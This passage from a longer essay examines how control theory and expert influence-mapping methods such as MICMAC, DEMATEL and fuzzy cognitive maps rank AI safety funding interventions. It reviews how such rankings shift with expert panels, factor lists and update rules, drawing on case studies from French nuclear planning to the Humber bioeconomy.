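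On two synthetic networks, a citation network and a network of company ownership, choosing nodes by control contribution gave control of more of the network than five other methods did. Starting with the nodes that had the fewest outgoing links did worst, behind even random choice. So although driver nodes tend not to be hubs, it doesn't follow that a funder should avoid hubs.

The finding about hubs also depends on what the model allows a hub to do. In the standard model, evaluations have a single level, which affects everything downstream. But a real evaluation team could, for example, spend a year on tests for regulators and do nothing for treaty inspectors. Liu and Barabási review a 2012 model by Nepusz and Vicsek in which a node can send a different signal along each outgoing arrow. In that model, the drivers are the nodes with more outgoing than incoming arrows, plus one node from each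 connected group where every node has as many outgoing arrows as incoming ones. On the four-arrow map, the drivers are training and evaluations, while the law, release conditions and verification need no outside signal.

### When levels fade on their own

The driver count for the four-arrow map also assumes that a factor's level stays the same until another factor or a signal changes it. *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (Cowan, Chastain and colleagues, 2011) argues that most real systems don't behave this way. Proteins break down, animals die, and neurons return to a resting state. The effects of safety work fade too, because trained researchers leave the field and tests go out of date as models improve.

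Cowan and colleagues include fading by subtracting a term pᵢxᵢ from the equation for each factor i, where pᵢ is the factor's rate of fading. This is mathematically the same as adding an arrow from the factor to itself. No two of these self-arrows share a starting point or an end point, so they form a matching that reaches every factor. By the minimum inputs theorem, any network then needs only one input signal. That signal has to enter at enough places for every factor to be downstream of it. On the four-arrow map, it only has to enter at training.

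One signal can separate factors that all depend on evaluations. Suppose verification fades faster than release conditions, because inspectors have to keep inspecting while a rule stays on the books. A funder could fund training heavily until both levels were high, then stop. Verification would drop sooner, briefly leaving strict release conditions with weak verification. The theory also allows signals of any size, including negative ones, but grants can't be negative.

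Training no longer suffices if all the factors fade at the same rate. *Exact Controllability of Complex Networks* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) shows that a network with known link strengths needs as many drivers as the largest number of independent eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue. An equal fading rate p moves every eigenvalue of the four-arrow map from 0 to −p but doesn't change the eigenvectors. Three of them are independent, so the map again needs three drivers. Training suffices only if the disclosure law, release conditions and verification fade at three different rates.

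Whether one driver is enough or three are needed therefore depends on whether some rates are exactly equal, which nobody could establish by measurement. Cowan and colleagues accept the one-signal result as mathematics but call it "neither reasonable nor practical" for real networks. They take it as a reason to doubt this use of structural controllability. They concede that ignoring fading may be reasonable when control acts much faster than levels fade. That defence seems weak for safety funding, because a training grant may take years to produce results and an evaluation can be obsolete within months.

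They suggest asking whether a system is almost uncontrollable, meaning that it can be controlled in principle but only with enormous inputs. In the example, release conditions and verification each fade at their own rate, and the closer those rates are, the larger the swings in training needed to separate the two. Halving a small difference between the rates roughly doubles the size of the swings required.

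Cowan and colleagues also distinguish reaching a state from staying there. Holding several outcomes at chosen levels takes at least as many independent inputs as there are outcomes. A funder who wanted to hold the disclosure law, release conditions and verification each at a chosen level would need at least three independent inputs, even if training alone could produce the combination for an instant. Policy goals usually have to last, so the number of inputs needed to hold a state is probably more relevant than the number needed to reach it.

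### The effort that control takes

Control theorists measure effort as "energy", the sum of the squared signals over time. Doubling a signal quadruples its energy, so energy is at best a loose stand-in for money. According to Liu and Barabási, the energy needed to move a network of N factors in its most difficult direction grows roughly as e^N with a single driver and as e^(N/N_D) with N_D drivers. For a network of 40 factors, that gives about 2 × 10¹⁷ with one driver, 55 with ten and 7 with twenty. The formulas leave out constants, so these figures show only relative scale. They still suggest that the smallest set of drivers is usually a bad place to act, and that adding a few more would make steering far easier.

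Small adjustments can be difficult as well. Liu and Barabási describe Sun and Motter's 2013 finding that when a linear system has fewer control signals than factors, the route to a nearby state that takes the least control effort usually isn't short. In one two-factor example, lowering one factor slightly requires first pushing the other from positive to negative. In safety policy, the equivalent might be temporarily relaxing release conditions to get slightly better verification, which few people would accept.

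All of this assumes linear effects, meaning that twice as much training always does twice as much good. Real effects often have thresholds. For example, a legislature either passes a law or doesn't. Some inputs are also useful only in combination. Control theorists have looked for equally general results about nonlinear systems since the 1970s, but Liu and Barabási conclude that a general theory may not be feasible. The existing results concern weaker properties such as local accessibility, which roughly means that inputs can move the system to some region of states near its current one.

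A linear model can still approximate small changes fairly well, such as a 5 percent increase in the number of evaluators. But a guarantee that the system can reach any state also covers states far from the present one, where the approximation is least reliable.

### Missing arrows

With only the pattern to go on, each arrow matters more. The rows below add single arrows to the four-arrow map, all of which have come up before as reasonable additions:

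| Arrow added | Number of drivers | In every smallest set | In some | In none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | T | D, R, V | E |
| D to E | 3 | T | D, R, V | E |
| V to D | 2 | T | R, V | D, E |
| D to T | 2 | None | D, R, V | T, E |
| T to D | 3 | T | E, D, R, V | None |

The feedback arrow from the disclosure law to evaluations, which caused trouble in the MICMAC analysis, makes no difference here. But if the law also creates demand for training, training goes from being in every smallest set to being in none. And if trained staff help write and enforce the law, evaluations can be a driver after all.

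Larger networks can be just as sensitive. Menichetti, Dall'Asta and Bianconi (2014), in *Network Controllability Is Determined by the Density of Low In-Degree and Out-Degree*, added links to the nodes that had few in a model network of 10,000 nodes. Adding 12 percent more links halved the number of drivers. They also found that in large random networks where every node has at least three links in and three out, almost none of the nodes are drivers.

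An influence map with 40 factors and 20 percent of its cells filled, as Arcade and colleagues recommend, averages nearly eight arrows into each factor and nearly eight out. Apart from factors with no incoming or no outgoing arrows, such a map may well need only one driver. If a matching reaches every factor, any of them can be that driver, so the method does not rank them. Ghasemi and colleagues find that the smallest possible number of drivers for a given set of link counts depends on how many nodes have no incoming or no outgoing links. On a dense map, the result may therefore mostly reflect where the group stopped drawing arrows.

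However, Liu and Barabási report that most real networks have few or no critical links, meaning links whose loss would increase the number of drivers. Liu, Slotine and Barabási likewise say in a conference abstract, also titled *Controllability of Complex Networks*, that many complex systems are relatively insensitive to the deletion of links. But deleting a link can change which sets of drivers work without changing how many drivers are needed. If the arrow from evaluations to the disclosure law is deleted, the four-arrow map still needs three drivers, but the law is now in every smallest set of drivers instead of only some.

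### The case for using the pattern alone

Defenders of structural controllability reply that incomplete knowledge is the reason to use it. Liu and Barabási argue that researchers can address many basic questions about control without a full description of the system. *Structural Controllability of Large-Scale Hypergraphs* (2026) makes a similar case for biology and other fields where researchers can often infer which components interact but not how strongly. The argument fits the five-intervention map fairly well, since there is better evidence for the map's arrows than for their strengths.

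The hypergraph paper also addresses a limitation of influence matrices, which have no cell for the joint effect of two factors on a third. A link in a hypergraph can join three or more nodes, so a hypergraph could represent an investigation that needs both trained staff and access to the model. In simulations with 100 nodes, whether drivers tended to avoid hubs depended on the network's structure. Drivers had fewer incoming links than average when a few hubs dominated the network, but in clustered and small-world networks they were about as central as other nodes or slightly more so.

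The defence assumes that the pattern of zero and nonzero entries is right. An empty cell on an influence map often stands for an effect that the group thought too weak to enter or left out because it was indirect. But structural controllability treats every empty cell as exactly zero. Cowan and colleagues make the same complaint about the missing self-arrows, arguing that a method that can vary only the nonzero entries is very sensitive to which entries are set to zero.

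Using workshop scores as the strengths would not help, because a scale from 0 to 3 makes many of them exactly equal. Yuan and colleagues show that identical strengths can greatly increase the number of drivers. If ten factors all affect one another with the same strength, controlling them takes nine drivers, but random strengths avoid this problem. An analyst who used the scores this way could get a long list of drivers that resulted from the scoring scale.

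The theory is more reliable when used only to identify dilations, where one grant can't change two outcomes independently in any lasting way. For example, someone who needs stricter release conditions soon, whatever happens to verification, can see from the map that funding evaluations won't be selective enough.

### Steering only a few outcomes

Safety work rarely requires control of everything. Gao, Liu and colleagues argue in *Target control of complex networks* (2014) that controlling an entire network is typically neither feasible nor necessary, and that the standard method overestimates the number of driver nodes when only some nodes need to be controlled. On the four-arrow map, steering release conditions and verification independently takes two signals, for example one to evaluations and one to verification. Steering release conditions alone takes one signal, which could go to training,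 evaluations or release conditions themselves.

A funder also can't act on every node. In *Control efficacy of complex networks*, Gao, Wang and Lai (2016) calculate how much of a network someone can control from any given set of nodes they can reach. They point out that outsiders can influence only a very limited part of a social network. This approach better suits a map that mixes interventions with conditions such as public trust, because the calculated drivers may include things that no grant can pay for.

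Most funders want to improve a few outcomes and don't need to be able to set each one to any value they choose. For a single outcome, controllability hardly narrows the choice, because any factor with a path to the outcome can change it. To choose among training, evaluations and release conditions, funders therefore need to know how strong the effects are and how long they take.

When the aim is to make many factors move together, the closest technical equivalent is pinning control, which means acting directly on a few nodes so that the whole network follows a desired course. *Chaotic Dependence and Degree-Structure Mechanisms in Optimal Pinning Control of Complex Networks* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) works out the best nodes to choose in undirected networks, using an approximation that keeps only each node's number of links. When only a few nodes can be acted on, the best choice is the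 most connected ones, which is the opposite of what the driver results suggest.

The best choice can also change abruptly as the budget grows. Suppose ten nodes tie for the fewest links. A budget for nine nodes should go to the nine biggest hubs, but with a budget for ten, the best choice may be the ten least connected nodes and no hubs. A funder working down a ranked list would add the tenth hub instead. It isn't clear that this result carries over to maps with one-way arrows, but it is a good reason to compare whole portfolios as well as single grants.

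*Controllability Allocation Scores for Targeted Network Intervention* (Sato, 2025) is the recent work closest to a funder's problem. Sato calls structural controllability "only a coarse guarantee", since the energy required may be prohibitive. Sato's method divides a fixed amount of effort among possible interventions to make chosen outcomes easy to steer. It can maximise the range of outcomes reachable with a given energy, or minimise the average energy needed to reach them. Sato shows that focusing on a few outcomes can fundamentally change the best allocation. The method requires a numerical strength for each arrow and a time horizon.

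With only one outcome and no limits on how to divide the effort, both versions assign all of it to the intervention with the strongest effect on that outcome within the horizon. Suppose the outcome is the level of verification, every arrow has strength 1 and nothing fades. A brief push on verification raises it by 1 immediately. After time t, the same push on evaluations raises verification by t, and a push on training raises it by t²/2. Sato's calculation squares these effects and adds them up over the horizon H, which gives H for verification, H³/3 for evaluations and H⁵/20 for training.

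Direct work on verification is therefore best for horizons up to about 1.7, evaluations from there to about 2.6, and training beyond that. One unit of time is how long a unit of evaluations takes to add a unit of verification, which might be a year or several. If every level also fades at a rate of 1 per unit of time, direct work on verification is best at every horizon. Two funders with the same map could have good reason to support different interventions, either because one can wait longer or because they disagree about how quickly the benefits of training fade. The calculation also assumes that a unit of effort costs the same everywhere, so comparing grants would require cost figures as well.

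## How rankings move when the experts or the list of factors change

All the calculations so far took the influence map as given. But a map reflects the judgement of the particular experts who made it, so a funder needs to know whether another group would have produced the same ranking.

### Different people, different maps

Several of the relevant studies use fuzzy cognitive maps, which are influence maps whose arrows have positive or negative weights, usually between −1 and 1. Each factor has a level, and an analyst updates the levels repeatedly until they settle.

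Vasslides and Jensen (2016), in *Fuzzy cognitive mapping in support of integrated ecosystem assessments*, interviewed 42 people about Barnegat Bay, an estuary in New Jersey: 19 scientists, 11 resource managers, six members of environmental groups and six local residents. Each person drew a map in a separate interview, which typically took about 90 minutes. Together they named 346 factors, which the researchers merged into 84 categories. The average map contained about 20 of the 84, so a typical person left out about three quarters of what the whole group thought relevant.

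The four groups still roughly agreed on what mattered most. Vasslides and Jensen ranked categories by the sum of their influence and dependence scores. The groups' top-four lists contained only eight different categories, six of which appeared on more than one list. Property development ranked first for managers and residents, and second, behind nutrients, for scientists and environmental groups.

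The groups agreed less about what each factor did. In the scientists' map, seagrass mostly responded to other factors, while in the residents' map it influenced other factors somewhat more than they influenced it. When the researchers simulated very low development, every group's map predicted less pollution and better water, but the bay's economic value rose in the managers' map and fell in those of the residents and environmental groups. Vasslides and Jensen think the groups had different things in mind. The managers linked less development to more fish and more recreation, while the environmental groups included taxes and land prices. A 0-to-3 scale would hide this disagreement about direction because it has no negative values.

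*How do human actions affect fisheries?* (2022) likewise reports that lobster fishers and marine scientists surveyed in Maine differed over the relative impact of pollution, among other things.

### Three matrices of the same goals

These studies let people choose their own factors. A stricter test would have independent panels score the same list under the same instructions, but a search found no such replication. The nearest substitute is *SDG interlinkage networks* (Dawes, 2022), which compares three matrices of links among the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals. One came from a 2015 expert analysis that covered 16 of the goals, one from a review of 177 reports and articles, and one from a survey that 50 experts answered.

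Dawes ranked the goals by how much progress each would receive from the others, which is closer to a dependence ranking than an influence ranking. In all three matrices, the goals on poverty, hunger and health scored high, and those on life below water and life on land scored low. However, economic growth scored much higher in the literature review than in the expert analysis, and education and industry were among the highest in the survey.

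Dawes also calculated which links policymakers should strengthen to speed up progress and spread it more evenly, and here the two matrices gave less similar results. In both the expert analysis and the literature review, the recommended links started from poverty, hunger and health. In the expert analysis, they led to education, gender equality, industry and responsible consumption. In the literature review, they led to water and responsible consumption, and economic growth was also a starting point.

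The three sources weren't fully independent, because the survey's organisers had invited the people who wrote the other two. The survey also had only one respondent covering industry and none covering gender equality, so a large negative arrow from industry to gender equality was one person's opinion.

### Turning words into numbers

Experts usually judge an effect to be weak, moderate or strong, and someone then has to turn those words into numbers. In *A new fuzzy linguistic approach to qualitative cross impact analysis*, Villacorta, Masegosa and colleagues represent each word by three numbers, for its lowest, most plausible and highest value. "Weak" becomes 1, 1, 2, "moderate" becomes 1, 2, 3 and "strong" becomes 2, 3, 3. They compared this fuzzy version of MICMAC with the ordinary one on an existing matrix of 50 factors in the future of rural France.

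The rankings barely moved. Kendall's tau-b, which equals 1 when two orders are identical, was between 0.946 and 0.976. At the lowest value, about 3 in every 100 pairs of factors changed order.

Villacorta and colleagues consider the fuzzy ranking more accurate because it accounts for vagueness in the judgements. This is doubtful for direct influence. To rank the factors, they convert each fuzzy total to a single number, giving the middle value four times the weight of either end. The result is the same as scoring weak, moderate and strong effects as 1.17, 2 and 2.83 from the start. Compared with scores of 1, 2 and 3, these favour factors with many weak effects.

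Their published totals make it possible to work out how many arrows of each strength the five leading factors had, and to try the 1, 3, 9 scale as well:

| Factor | Weak, moderate and strong arrows | Scored 1, 2, 3 | Fuzzy score | Scored 1, 3, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 11, 18, 4 | 59 | 60.2 | 101 |
| 5 | 11, 7, 8 | 49 | 49.5 | 104 |
| 4 | 14, 10, 4 | 46 | 47.7 | 80 |
| 32 | 22, 12, 0 | 46 | 49.7 | 58 |
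| 19 | 5, 10, 6 | 43 | 42.8 | 89 |

Factor 32 has no strong arrows, but it ranks second on the fuzzy scale because it has so many weak ones. On the 1, 3, 9 scale it ranks last of the five, and factor 5 replaces factor 37 in first place. All three scales fit the same verbal judgements. The high correlations therefore show mainly that two similar scales give similar rankings. They also don't measure whether the experts would give the same answers twice, because the researchers themselves converted the original scores into words.

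### Splitting and merging factors

The list of factors affects the ranking even when everyone agrees about how the world works. Suppose that a group lists international verification (V) as two items, one for checking computing power and one for checking reported evaluations. Evaluations (E) now have four outgoing arrows, although nothing in the world has changed. A group that preferred a shorter list might instead merge the disclosure law, release conditions and verification into a single item called "rules". The four-arrow map then gives these results:

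| | Original map | V split in two | D, R and V merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score of evaluations | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Direct score of training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DEMATEL score of evaluations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DEMATEL score of training | 0.67 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Retention above which training leads | 2/3 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Number of drivers | 3 | 4 | 1 |

With the merged list, training's DEMATEL score goes from well below that of evaluations to twice as high. A panel of lawyers would probably list many kinds of rules, and a panel of educators many kinds of training, so each panel's ranking would partly reflect its expertise.

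Crielaard, Quax and colleagues (2023), in *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams*, tested this on a published model of obesity. They drew the same system in five defensible ways: a simplified baseline and four variants that added intermediate steps, added those steps plus the quantities needed to compute them, merged two feedback loops, or removed a redundant factor. The redundant factor was the gap between a person's body mass index (BMI) and their ideal BMI. Because the gap can be calculated from those two numbers, a simulation would give identical results without it.

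Crielaard and colleagues then ranked the factors by two common measures. Betweenness centrality counts how many of the shortest chains between other factors pass through a factor, and closeness centrality reflects how short the chains from a factor to the others are. They calculated each measure twice, once following the direction of the arrows and once ignoring it, which gave four rankings. Three of the four changed between drawings. The fourth, closeness with directed arrows, had the same top factor in every drawing except the one with merged loops, but they suspect that even this consistency was a coincidence.

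Some of the shifts would matter for policy. In the baseline, the social norm about weight ranked above individual BMI on betweenness, but adding the intermediate steps reversed their order. The first ranking might lead to a community-wide campaign for healthy diets, and the second to help for individuals. Crielaard and colleagues didn't test MICMAC or DEMATEL, and their evidence comes from one system, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

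Adding an intermediate step also changes how much an effect counts in the five-intervention example. If half of an effect survives each further arrow, training's effect on verification counts as one half. Adding "supply of qualified evaluators" between training and evaluations reduces it to one quarter. An analyst could correct for this by assuming that more of the effect survives each shorter step, but DEMATEL applies the same rate to the whole map.

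Giving each of the two verification items half the weight also partly corrects for splitting. Evaluations would then keep their score of 3. But somebody has to decide that the two halves together deserve the same weight as the disclosure law, and the influence matrix doesn't contain that information.

### Factors that nobody listed

Leaving out a factor can do more damage than splitting one. Panda and Kosko, in *Controlled Causal Hallucinations Can Estimate Phantom Nodes in Multiexpert Mixtures*, call a missing factor a "phantom node". Their example is a five-factor fuzzy cognitive map of a dolphin pod. The dolphins rest, a threat such as a shark appears, they cluster and flee, they tire, and they rest again. Without the threat factor, the map predicts that the dolphins will rest forever.

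Panda and Kosko tested predictions, not rankings, but their matrix shows how removing a factor can change a ranking. If signs are ignored, rest, threat and flight each have a direct influence score of 3 on the full map, while fatigue and clustering each have 2. Removing the threat lowers the score of every remaining factor except fatigue, which had no arrow to the threat. Fatigue then ties with rest and flight for first place.

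The same study also tested a way to compensate for missing factors. Three simulated experts each left out a different factor, and an algorithm added an unnamed factor to each expert's map. It adjusted that factor's arrows until the map's behaviour approximated the true cycle. One of the three maps still settled into a fixed state instead of cycling, but an equal-weight average of all three predicted the cycle correctly.

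This is encouraging for systems with recorded behaviour. But the algorithm needed the true cycle to train on, and nobody has a comparable record of how AI safety interventions affect one another over time. The repaired maps also matched the behaviour without recovering the correct arrows, which a ranking depends on.

More interviews would find some of the missing factors. In the Barnegat Bay study, new categories became rare within each group after interviews with 19 scientists and 11 managers. The residents and the environmental groups, with six people each, were still adding new ones.

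However, people with similar backgrounds may all miss the same thing. The five-intervention map omits evaluators' access to AI models, so training looks like the only way to improve evaluations. But a lack of access can limit an evaluation as much as a lack of staff. If the map included access, with an arrow to evaluations, access would score the same as training on every measure of influence used so far.

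### Missing and false arrows

The four-arrow map is small enough to check every possible mistake about a single arrow. A group can wrongly omit one of the four arrows or wrongly add one of 16 others. The table shows who comes first after each of these 20 changes:

| Ranking method | Evaluations alone | Training alone | Tie for first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct influence | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| DEMATEL | 14 | 0 | 6 |
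| Number of factors reached | 1 | 15 | 4 |

The direct ranking is the most stable because evaluations start with a lead of two arrows and one mistaken arrow changes that lead by at most one. But a funder can't choose a method on stability alone. Ranking by direct influence always puts evaluations first, and ranking by the number of factors reached usually puts training first, so the choice of method matters more here than any one mistaken arrow.

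On larger maps, analysts can simulate random errors. Dawes did this for uncertainty about whether links are positive or negative, generating 100,000 versions of the matrix and choosing each link's sign at random in proportion to the number of sources supporting each sign. In the literature review, 123 sources described a positive effect of the energy goal on the water goal and 61 described a negative one, so that link was negative in about a third of the versions.

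Some results were much less certain than they appeared in the averaged matrix. The goals on water, life below water and life on land made progress in some versions and went backwards in others. The values for education, gender equality and industry varied much less. Dawes traced the large swings to a few heavily weighted links that changed sign. A group could use the same approach to find which arrows are worth investigating before relying on a ranking.

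### One map, four orders

Even a finished map can give several answers, depending on how the analyst updates it. Knight, Lloyd and Penn (2014), in *Linear and sigmoidal fuzzy cognitive maps*, write the update as

xₙ₊₁ = f(Axₙ)

where xₙ lists the factors' levels after n rounds, A holds the weights of the arrows, and f is a function that the analyst chooses. A linear f leaves the sums as they are, a step function turns each into 0 or 1, and a sigmoid squeezes each into the range from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve.

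Their example has three factors. Factor 1 affects factor 2 with weight 0.3 and factor 3 with weight 0.5. Factor 3 affects factor 2 with weight 0.8, and factor 2 affects factor 3 with weight 0.3. They tried four procedures, and solving the equations gives a different final order each time:

| Procedure | Order of final levels |
|---|---|
| Linear | 1, 2, 3 |
| Step | 1, then 2 and 3 tied |
| Sigmoid, where only factor 1 carries over its previous level | 2, 1, 3 |
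| Sigmoid, where every factor carries over its previous level | 2, 3, 1 |

Knight and colleagues also worked out when a procedure gives only one order. With the linear rule, the order is unique if the levels settle and all the factors without causes start at the same level, whatever the starting levels of the other factors. The levels are sure to settle if, for each factor with causes, the absolute weights of the arrows into it from factors with causes add up to less than 1.

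A map that uses a sigmoid has a single resting point if the curve is shallow enough. With a steeper curve, a two-factor example has three stable resting points, and the starting levels determine which one the map reaches. This is a problem for workshop maps because nobody can say exactly what the starting level of a factor like public trust is.

A ranking can be unique and still not show what a funder would gain by changing any of the interventions. If every arrow on the four-arrow map has a weight of 0.5 and training stays at 1, evaluations settle at 0.5, and the disclosure law, release conditions and verification settle at 0.25. This ranks the interventions by their final levels, which fall with distance from training.

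Software can introduce similar problems. Crielaard and colleagues warn that the closeness function in NetworkX, a popular Python package, measures how easily other factors reach a given factor, so anyone looking for the most influential factors has to adapt it.

### What averaging and discussion can fix

A group can remove some scoring error by averaging across more than one panel. If 16 people score how strongly one factor affects another and their mistakes are independent, the average will typically be only a quarter as far off as one person's score. *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios* proposes crowdsourcing largely because critics of cross-impact analysis often complain that it relies on a few experts who score inconsistently.

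Averaging works less well when people disagree about whether an effect is positive or negative. If half a panel thinks a disclosure law strongly encourages testing and the other half thinks it strongly discourages it, the average is zero, though nobody on the panel thinks the law has no effect. Similarly, in the literature review that Dawes used, sources reported at least some negative effects for 100 of the 272 possible links, but only 16 links were negative after averaging.

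Combining maps also changes their structure. Vasslides and Jensen added everyone's arrows together, so an arrow stayed on the combined map even if only one person had drawn it. Individual maps averaged 30 to 64 arrows, depending on the group, while the combined map had 1,071. The added arrows matter a lot for driver nodes because structural controllability ignores an arrow's strength. Individual maps had about five factors with no incoming arrows, each of which had to be a driver, while the combined map had no such factors. If the list of factors is fixed, interviewing more people will almost always add arrows, which can never increase the number of drivers.

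Discussion is better than averaging for disagreements about direction, because people can explain what they meant. The managers and environmental groups at Barnegat Bay might have found that they meant different parts of the economy. But Vasslides and Jensen interviewed people separately because earlier research they cite suggests that groups tend to converge on the majority view and that powerful members can dominate. It probably makes sense to collect separate maps first, then discuss the arrows on which they differ most.

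Neither approach corrects a mistake that everyone shares, and neither helps much with the list of factors if the organisers settle it before scoring begins. Scores from a hundred people on the same five interventions would not show that the list left out access to models, or that splitting verification in two would have raised the score of evaluations. To find out how much the list matters, a funder would need to have at least two groups draw up lists separately, then compare the resulting rankings.

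## Results from energy, development and regional policy

Rankings that shift with the panel and the list of factors could still be useful if people who acted on them got good results. But studies that compare an old ranking with later events are very hard to find, although analysts have used MICMAC for about fifty years. In *MICMAC in Prospective and Foresight Studies*, Balouli (2026) counted 921 English-language journal articles on it from 2016 to 2025, with the yearly number rising from 26 to 197. This popularity is weak evidence of accuracy, because a journal can publish a ranking long before anyone could know whether it was right.

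### French nuclear power

MICMAC grew out of a study of the future of nuclear power in France, which the French atomic energy commission (CEA) started in 1972. In *Méthode de hiérarchisation des éléments d'un système*, Duperrin and Godet (1973) wanted to know which factors might change the trends that forecasters had projected to the end of the century. Most forecasting models used a few measurable quantities, but Duperrin and Godet thought that many of the important factors were qualitative.

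The study group listed 51 factors and recorded, for each pair, whether one acted directly on the other. That meant 2,550 yes-or-no judgements. SEMA's *Prospective et aide à la décision*, a brochure from the mid-1970s by the consulting firm that Godet had joined, gives the ranks of four of the factors:

| Factor | Direct rank | Indirect rank |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to external effects | 5 | 1 |
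| Problems in finding sites for plants | 32 | 10 |
| Accidental nuclear disaster | 26 | 15 |
| Revolutionary invention or technical development | 10 | 29 |

SEMA interpreted the first factor as collective psychology and public opinion. It believed that the analysis had shown their importance as early as 1972, and that they explained both the nuclear power debate that began in 1975 and the first slowdown in the building programme of EDF, the state electricity company. SEMA explained the rise of accidents similarly, arguing that a disaster's psychological effects would be more important and last longer than its direct ones.

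The evidence supports some of this. The group filled in its matrix before the public debate, so it wasn't simply repeating the news. Finding sites did become difficult, and in 1981 the government cancelled a plant planned for Plogoff, in Brittany, after years of local protest.

However, public sensitivity already ranked fifth out of 51 on the direct scores, so matrix multiplication wasn't needed to identify it as important. The indirect ranking differed much more on siting, which rose 22 places, and on a technical breakthrough, which fell 19. Plogoff is some evidence for ranking siting higher. The lower rank for a technical breakthrough is almost impossible to test, because it concerns what an invention would change if it arrived, and no such invention transformed the French programme.

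France also went on to build about sixty reactors between 1970 and 1999, which came to supply 78 percent of its electricity. A small circle of state bodies ran the programme and for a long time kept political influence out. Most people wouldn't expect this if public opinion were the strongest influence on the system. A defender of the ranking could reply that opposition kept the programme smaller, or that opinion was influential but mostly favourable. The ranking gives neither the direction nor the size of an effect, so it fits all these histories and events could hardly have refuted it.

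SEMA, which was selling the method, also chose which factors to print. It printed four of the 51 and left out those ranked second to ninth, which may or may not have turned out to matter. The brochure does warn readers not to take MICMAC's results literally and to use them only to guide their thinking.

There is also some doubt about what the ranks measured. SEMA describes counting the paths that start from each factor, usually paths eight or nine arrows long. Duperrin and Godet (1974), in *Prospective des systèmes*, instead ranked factors by the number of loops that pass through them, because they held that feedback drives a system's development. When the five-intervention map includes the arrow from the disclosure law back to evaluations, only those two interventions belong to a loop. Researcher training would score zero by this measure, although everything else on the map depends on it.

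The 1974 report was more careful than many later applications. Duperrin and Godet suggested filling in the matrix twice, once by asking what each factor influences and once by asking what influences it, and studying the differences. They gave arrows a plus or minus sign and used a second program, MICROBE, to find short loops and sort them into those that amplify a change and those that dampen it. They compared a matrix to a freeze-frame from a film and thought a proper analysis would need a separate matrix for every state the system could be in. For AI safety, this might mean one map for a world with a binding international agreement and another for a world without one.

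The work reached the organisations making the decisions. *Les scénarios du développement de l'énergie nucléaire à l'horizon 2000* (Duperrin, Godet and Puiseux, 1975) describes a joint CEA and EDF group that met throughout 1974. The group first identified the factors driving nuclear development, then studied events that might change its course before 2000. But SEMA doesn't name any reactor, site or budget that changed because of the ranking.

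### Advice to the offshore oil industry

SEMA's main example, which is closer to a business decision, is a study that several clients paid for of the conditions the offshore oil industry would face up to 1990. The analysts put roughly a hundred factors into the matrix. In the matrix, technical factors were highly influential but also highly dependent on outside conditions, especially politics. SEMA concluded that the industry should prepare to respond to demand rather than try to create growth through new technology. In particular, a fleet of new platforms would not expand offshore activity, contrary to what Norwegian shipowners may have believed.

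This advice is useful if it is right. It came from the combination of high influence and high dependence, so a ranking by influence alone would not have produced it and might have encouraged the shipowners.

Experts in the study then estimated the probabilities of six developments by 1990, including continued American leadership, solidarity among the OPEC countries and strong offshore growth. Most of these statements are a bit vague, but someone could still have scored them in 1990, unlike the ranking, which had no date or outcome attached.

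### A 65-factor ranking for an African country

African Futures, a United Nations Development Programme project that supported long-term national planning, applied MICMAC to 65 factors affecting an African country. Arcade and colleagues print the full direct and indirect rankings. These are some of the changes:

| Factor | Direct rank | Indirect rank |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity for economic management | 1 | 1 |
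| Rapid urbanisation | 2 | 7 |
| Productivity of investment | 3 | 10 |
| Nature and quality of state intervention | 8 | 2 |
| Malfunctioning institutions | 9 | 4 |
| Results of development aid | 10 | 3 |
| Civil society's degree of expression | 13 | 5 |
| Quality of economic infrastructure | 15 | 31 |
| Inadequate land management | 27 | 47 |

The two rankings are fairly similar overall, with a rank correlation of about 0.92 and an average shift of about six places per factor. How much the differences matter depends on how many factors a planner can work on. The two top tens share nine factors, with civil society's expression replacing inadequate agricultural policies. But the two top fives share only economic management, so a planner with money for five priorities would replace four of them.

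Most of the factors that rose into the top five concern institutions, while several of those that fell concern production, such as investment, infrastructure and industrial policy. This may reflect real indirect effects, since a badly run state can damage investment, schools and farming through many intermediate steps. But it could also come from the way people fill in matrices. A broad factor like "state intervention" seems to affect almost everything, so a group may draw arrows from it to many factors that themselves have many arrows, and multiplying the matrix would then raise its rank. We can't tell from the ranks alone which explanation is right.

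It's also unclear what a government should do about development aid's third place, which could be an argument for more aid, better-managed aid, or less aid if the results so far had been bad. Other factors are worded as problems, such as "malfunctioning institutions". Duperrin and Godet had already noted that rewording a factor can reverse the signs of its arrows, and a ranking that ignores signs doesn't show this.

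Arcade and colleagues judged the whole system rather unstable because many of its factors were both influential and dependent. Several factors therefore ranked near the top for influence partly because of the same links that made the effects of acting on them uncertain.

There seems to be no published account of a government decision based on this ranking, or of how the ranking compared with later events. Such a comparison would be hard because Arcade and colleagues refer only to "an African country". The ranking probably took considerable effort to produce, since they estimate that a full structural analysis takes three to six months.

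### Driver nodes in the Humber region

The Humber estuary in northern England has oil refineries, chemical plants, food factories and some of Britain's busiest ports. Local organisations saw an opportunity in a bio-based economy, in which crops and waste replace fossil fuels as the raw material for energy and chemicals. The research that followed is probably the best test so far of network controllability as a policy tool, because the people who mapped the network also had some power over the region.

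For *Participatory Development and Analysis of a Fuzzy Cognitive Map*, Penn, Knight and colleagues spent a year getting to know industrial and political groups in the area and interviewed 18 people in depth. Eleven people from companies, local authorities and non-governmental organisations then attended a one-day workshop. They listed the factors they thought important, drew arrows between them, and labelled each effect positive or negative and strong or weak. The map used for the control analysis had 16 factors and 27 arrows, about 11 percent of the 240 possible.

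In a second session, participants agreed on some corrections to the map and described two alternative causal structures. Penn and colleagues ran the different versions with both a linear and a sigmoid update rule. The results were broadly similar but had some significant differences, and the team recommended that future projects routinely try several rules.

They then used the minimum inputs theorem to find driver nodes. Under the theory, all the smallest sets of drivers are equally good, so the team computed every one and asked the participants to score how much they could influence each factor in practice. The team could then use the scores to rank the sets by how much control local people had over them.

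The five interventions show how this works. On the four-arrow map, a smallest set of drivers consists of researcher training (T) plus any two of the disclosure law (D), release conditions (R) and international verification (V). Suppose a foundation and a foreign ministry each score their own ability to influence these interventions from 0 to 3, and that a set's score is the sum of its members' scores. The numbers here are invented:

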